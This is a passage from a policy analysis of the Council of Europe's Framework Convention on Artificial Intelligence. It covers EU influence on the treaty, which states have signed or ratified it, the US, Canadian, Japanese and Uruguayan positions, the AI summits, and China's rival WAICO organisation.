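Many people in Brussels see the convention as a way to spread European rules. The Commission's proposal to ratify it, published by EU Monitor as *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), begins with the AI Act, which it describes as "setting a standard globally". José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha, the two members of the European Parliament who led its work on the treaty, linked it to a "European model" of AI, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hoxtell found that the Commission got several of the AI Act's ideas into the convention, including supervised environments for testing new systems and duties that increase with risk.

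The legal text better supports the opposite view, that countries can meet shared principles by their own means. The convention has no list of banned uses, product checks or fines, the features that distinguish the AI Act. Its definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, whose members include the United States and Japan. Article 27 requires EU members to apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, and extends this only to parties that those rules already bind. Ukraine's declaration shows that even a country seeking to join the EU can choose a different approach to companies. A government in Asia or Latin America could therefore ratify the convention without copying any part of the AI Act.

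This could change once the Conference of the Parties begins to interpret the convention. The Conference's rules of procedure are still unwritten, and the Council of the European Union's decision sets out the EU's aim of getting 27 votes, one for each member state. With those votes, the EU would hold 27 of 47 even if all 20 other signatories ratified. The Conference's recommendations would not be binding, but they would shape what counts as good practice, and a bloc of that size could bring them closer to the AI Act.

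The parties must adopt the rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force, so any of them could block the EU's request. If that happens, the decision calls on the Commission to propose that the 27 EU states join the convention alongside the EU. Non-European countries that want a say in the voting system have a reason to ratify early, since those that join after the rules are adopted will have to accept the system already in place.

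## What non-European states have done, at the summits and since

By early November 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina had ratified it, so no country outside Europe had accepted its obligations.

Some websites overstate the treaty's progress. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), on BABL AI's website, gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. None of the three had ratified the treaty, and France had not signed it.

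Nine states and the EU signed on the first day, before Berset took office. Eleven more states have signed since. Three of them are outside Europe: Canada and Japan, which signed on 11 February 2025, and Uruguay, which signed on 2 September 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database lists only four signatories after Uruguay, all members of the Council of Europe: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania. Non-European countries made up almost a third of the signatory states in September 2025 and make up a quarter now.

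### Whether all G7 members have signed

Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed the convention, but the other G7 countries, France, Germany and Italy, have not. A 2026 Council of Europe leaflet nonetheless claims "21 signatories including all G7 members". The convention still covers France, Germany and Italy because the EU has signed and ratified it, and under EU law the EU's treaties also bind its member states.

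The leaflet's two figures are also based on different ways of counting the EU. If the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, it also counts for the other 24 member states, and the total is 47 countries. If the EU counts once, there are 21 signatories, and three G7 countries are missing. More accurately, four G7 countries have signed but not ratified, and the EU's ratification covers the other three.

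### The United States

The Biden administration signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, after winning much of what it wanted on the treatment of private companies. It left office in January 2025 without ratifying it. Ratification would normally require the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

On 4 February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the international organisations and treaties that the United States had joined. After the review, he directed the government to leave 66 bodies in a memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). They include the Venice Commission, which advises governments on constitutional law and is part of the Council of Europe, and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet.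 The AI convention is not on the list, but this is weak evidence that the administration accepts it, because the review covered only treaties that the United States had already joined. Trump also wrote that he was still reviewing further findings.

The administration has been much clearer about international rules on AI in general. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation, told governments in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said that AI governance had to be local and warned other countries against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He could object to a flexible treaty as symbolic and to a strict one as a sacrifice of self-determination, so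 no redraft of the convention is likely to satisfy him.

The convention would require little change to the domestic policy Kratsios described. He favours separate rules for each sector, which the convention permits and Switzerland plans to use. He also accepted that the public will not trust AI without some safeguards. He objects to international control of AI, even though American negotiators helped make this treaty undemanding.

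Neither the memorandum nor the speech mentions the American signature, which was still in the Dutch database on 23 October 2026. A government that no longer intends to ratify a treaty can announce this formally, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Leaving the signature in place has no downside for the administration and helps the Council of Europe. Its *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) lists the United States among the signatories that reflect the treaty's "global reach".

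### Israel, Canada, Japan and Uruguay

Israel signed on the same day as the United States, before Berset became Secretary General. It has not ratified the convention or declared how it would deal with private companies.

Canada gave the fullest reasons for signing, though none of the three ministers who explained them mentioned Berset. In Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Mélanie Joly, then foreign minister, said the treaty would strengthen cooperation on AI across the Atlantic and with developing countries. François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister, linked it to Canada's G7 presidency that year. The minister responsible for the civil service said it fitted a planned strategy for AI in government, the area where the convention is strictest.

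Canada had no general AI law when it signed. A government bill to create one had lapsed a month earlier, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended parliament. Ratification involves the provinces, which run hospitals and schools and have their own privacy laws. The federal government consulted them, along with Indigenous partners, experts and the public, before signing. Canada could use the convention's reservation for federal states.

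Japan's interest goes back to the negotiations. In October 2023, *International Collaboration in AI Governance* (Ema, Ichikawa and colleagues) advised the Japanese government to use the convention to spread AI rules based on values that the G7 countries share. Japan had mostly dealt with AI through guidelines, and the paper said it would need to check whether these were enough or whether it needed new laws. It would also need a workable way of assessing risks and an independent oversight body with more AI experts. The final text made the first task easier by letting governments meet some duties through guidance, but it still requires the oversight body.

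Japan has not ratified the convention, but it has kept up its ties with the Council of Europe. In February 2026 it gave 45,000 euros for a Venice Commission symposium on AI, according to the Council's *Japan funds Venice Commission symposium on AI* (2026). Trump had ordered the United States to leave the commission seven weeks earlier.

Uruguay was the first Latin American country to sign the treaty (Council of Europe, 2025), though it probably signed later than its government had intended. On 25 February 2025, four days before leaving office, President Luis Lacalle Pou authorised the ambassador in Paris to sign, in a resolution from Uruguay's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). The ambassador signed in September, under President Yamandú Orsi, who comes from a rival party. The treaty therefore seems to have support from both sides of Uruguayan politics, although the resolution gives no reasons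 for joining.

### The negotiators that have not signed

Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru helped negotiate the convention and could sign it now. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has urged all member and observer states, including Mexico and the Holy See, to sign and ratify it.

Unfamiliarity with the Council of Europe seems unlikely to explain why the six have not signed, since all of them already belong to at least one of its other treaties. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica and Peru have joined the Convention on Cybercrime, Argentina and Mexico have joined Convention 108, and the Holy See has been a party to the European Cultural Convention since 1962. Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru also endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, supporting shared principles that created no obligations. These four may see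 little to gain from a treaty that would require them to run an oversight body and write reports.

### What the signatures show about Berset's influence

Berset attended Montenegro's signing in November 2024, according to the Council of Europe, and opened the workshop that followed the Canadian and Japanese ceremony. His deputy, Bjørn Berge, attended Uruguay's signing. Attending such ceremonies is part of the job, so their presence is weak evidence that either man persuaded these states to sign.

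Canada and Japan signed less than five months after Berset took office, following years of negotiation and, in Canada's case, a public consultation. Both were probably well on the way to signing before he arrived. Lacalle Pou authorised Uruguay's signature two weeks after the Paris ceremony, which may have prompted the decision. All three countries signed before Berset's UN reception speech of September 2025, his Davos speech and his *TIME* article. No country outside Europe has signed since.

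Only 11 states outside the Council of Europe could sign, and five have, so it would be unfair to conclude that Berset's appeals have failed. Even if he persuaded President Chapo of Mozambique when they met in New York, Mozambique cannot join yet, and a letter asking for an invitation would not appear in the treaty lists. For now, the best test of Berset's influence is whether any of the six remaining negotiating states signs.

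### The AI summits and the convention

The AI summits began in November 2023 with a small meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain about the dangers of advanced AI. Later summits were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each host drafts a statement and invites other governments to endorse it. The Council of Europe does not run the summits, and the convention has no legal link to them, but they bring together ministers whom Berset would like to sign the convention.

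The Paris summit came closest to helping the convention directly. On 11 February 2025, Canada and Japan signed it at a ceremony in the Council of Europe's Paris office. The summit closed that afternoon with a statement in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. China, France, India and the EU supported the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. The British government cited the national interest. The Americans gave no official reason, though Vice President J.D. Vance warned in his speech against excessive restrictions on American companies.

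The United States and the United Kingdom had both signed the convention five months before they refused the statement. The United States had changed presidents in between, which explains its reversal. But in the United Kingdom, Keir Starmer's government signed the binding treaty and then refused to endorse the voluntary statement. The United Kingdom had given up very little by signing.

The New Delhi summit attracted far more support. By 21 February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed its declaration, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to the Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The Pioneer's *81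 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* also lists Iran and Myanmar as endorsers. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

| | New Delhi Declaration | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 91 countries and organisations | 20 states and the EU have signed; one state and the EU have ratified |
| United States | Endorsed | Signed, not ratified |
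| China | Endorsed | Took no part in the negotiations and has not joined |
| Duties | None | Binding on those that ratify, once it is in force |
| Speed | 88 endorsements by the end of the summit | Two years of negotiation; not in force more than two years after opening for signature |
| Leaving | No procedure | Formal notice of a little over three months |

China, India and Russia endorsed the declaration because it imposed no obligations on them. This also makes it easy for governments to change course. The Trump administration declined one summit statement and endorsed the next a year later, with no legal consequences either time. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation on AI while rejecting binding rules. If so, the American endorsement in New Delhi does not make US ratification of the convention more likely.

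The summits have also moved away from the convention's subject. Brookings describes the New Delhi meeting, which was open to 300,000 people, as closer to a trade show than a policy conference. Much of the discussion was about how countries could get access to AI and keep some control over it. Kratsios announced American loans, technical volunteers and help for local companies that want to build on American technology. The convention offers nothing comparable for governments that come to a summit seeking computer chips and finance.

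Thomas Schneider, who chaired the convention's negotiations, is helping to prepare the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider (2026) told the New Delhi meeting that the convention was meant for every country that values human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He was more modest than Berset about what it could do. He compared AI to engines, which countries govern through thousands of technical, legal and social rules. Countries agree more on the rules for aircraft than on those for cars. He thinks the convention will need many other rules alongside it, some of them voluntary. He said Switzerland had not yet chosen the Geneva summit's focus.

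The Council of Europe is already using preparations for the Geneva summit to promote the treaty. In September 2026 it held a conference at ETH Zurich as part of a "Road to Geneva" initiative. The keynote was on AI and the New Democratic Pact for Europe, an odd choice of topic before a worldwide summit. The six remaining negotiators could sign the treaty in Geneva, as Canada and Japan did in Paris, but countries such as India and Kenya could not.

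### African states and the Chinese-led organisation

The workshop after the Paris ceremony had the same problem. The programme, published by the Council of Europe, describes the African countries the workshop was meant to reach as "like-minded". But the four with speakers on the panel, Egypt, Madagascar, Morocco and Tanzania, could not join the convention then and still cannot.

China has since offered them an organisation to join. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its headquarters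 will be in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Serbia and ten African states, as The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reported. Seven more countries signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). One of them was Tanzania, less than 18 months after a member of its parliament spoke at the Paris workshop.

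WAICO gained 36 signatories in about two weeks, while the convention has gained 20 states in two years. The comparison favors WAICO because agreeing to cooperate is easier than promising to protect people from their own government's use of AI. WAICO's signatures are no better evidence than the convention's of what governments will do later, but they do show that many countries outside Europe want a say in how the world governs AI. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) gives one reason. Görgen, an adviser in Brazil's development ministry, fears that institutions created "only in Washington and its allied forums" would serve their own members and leave other countries to deal with the consequences. He does not discuss the convention, but the same complaint could be made about a treaty that most of the world had no part in writing.

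Countries can join both WAICO and Council of Europe treaties. Georgia has signed both the AI convention and the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan and Brazil, both founders of WAICO, each signed or joined a different Council of Europe treaty in October 2026, three months after the WAICO ceremony in Shanghai.
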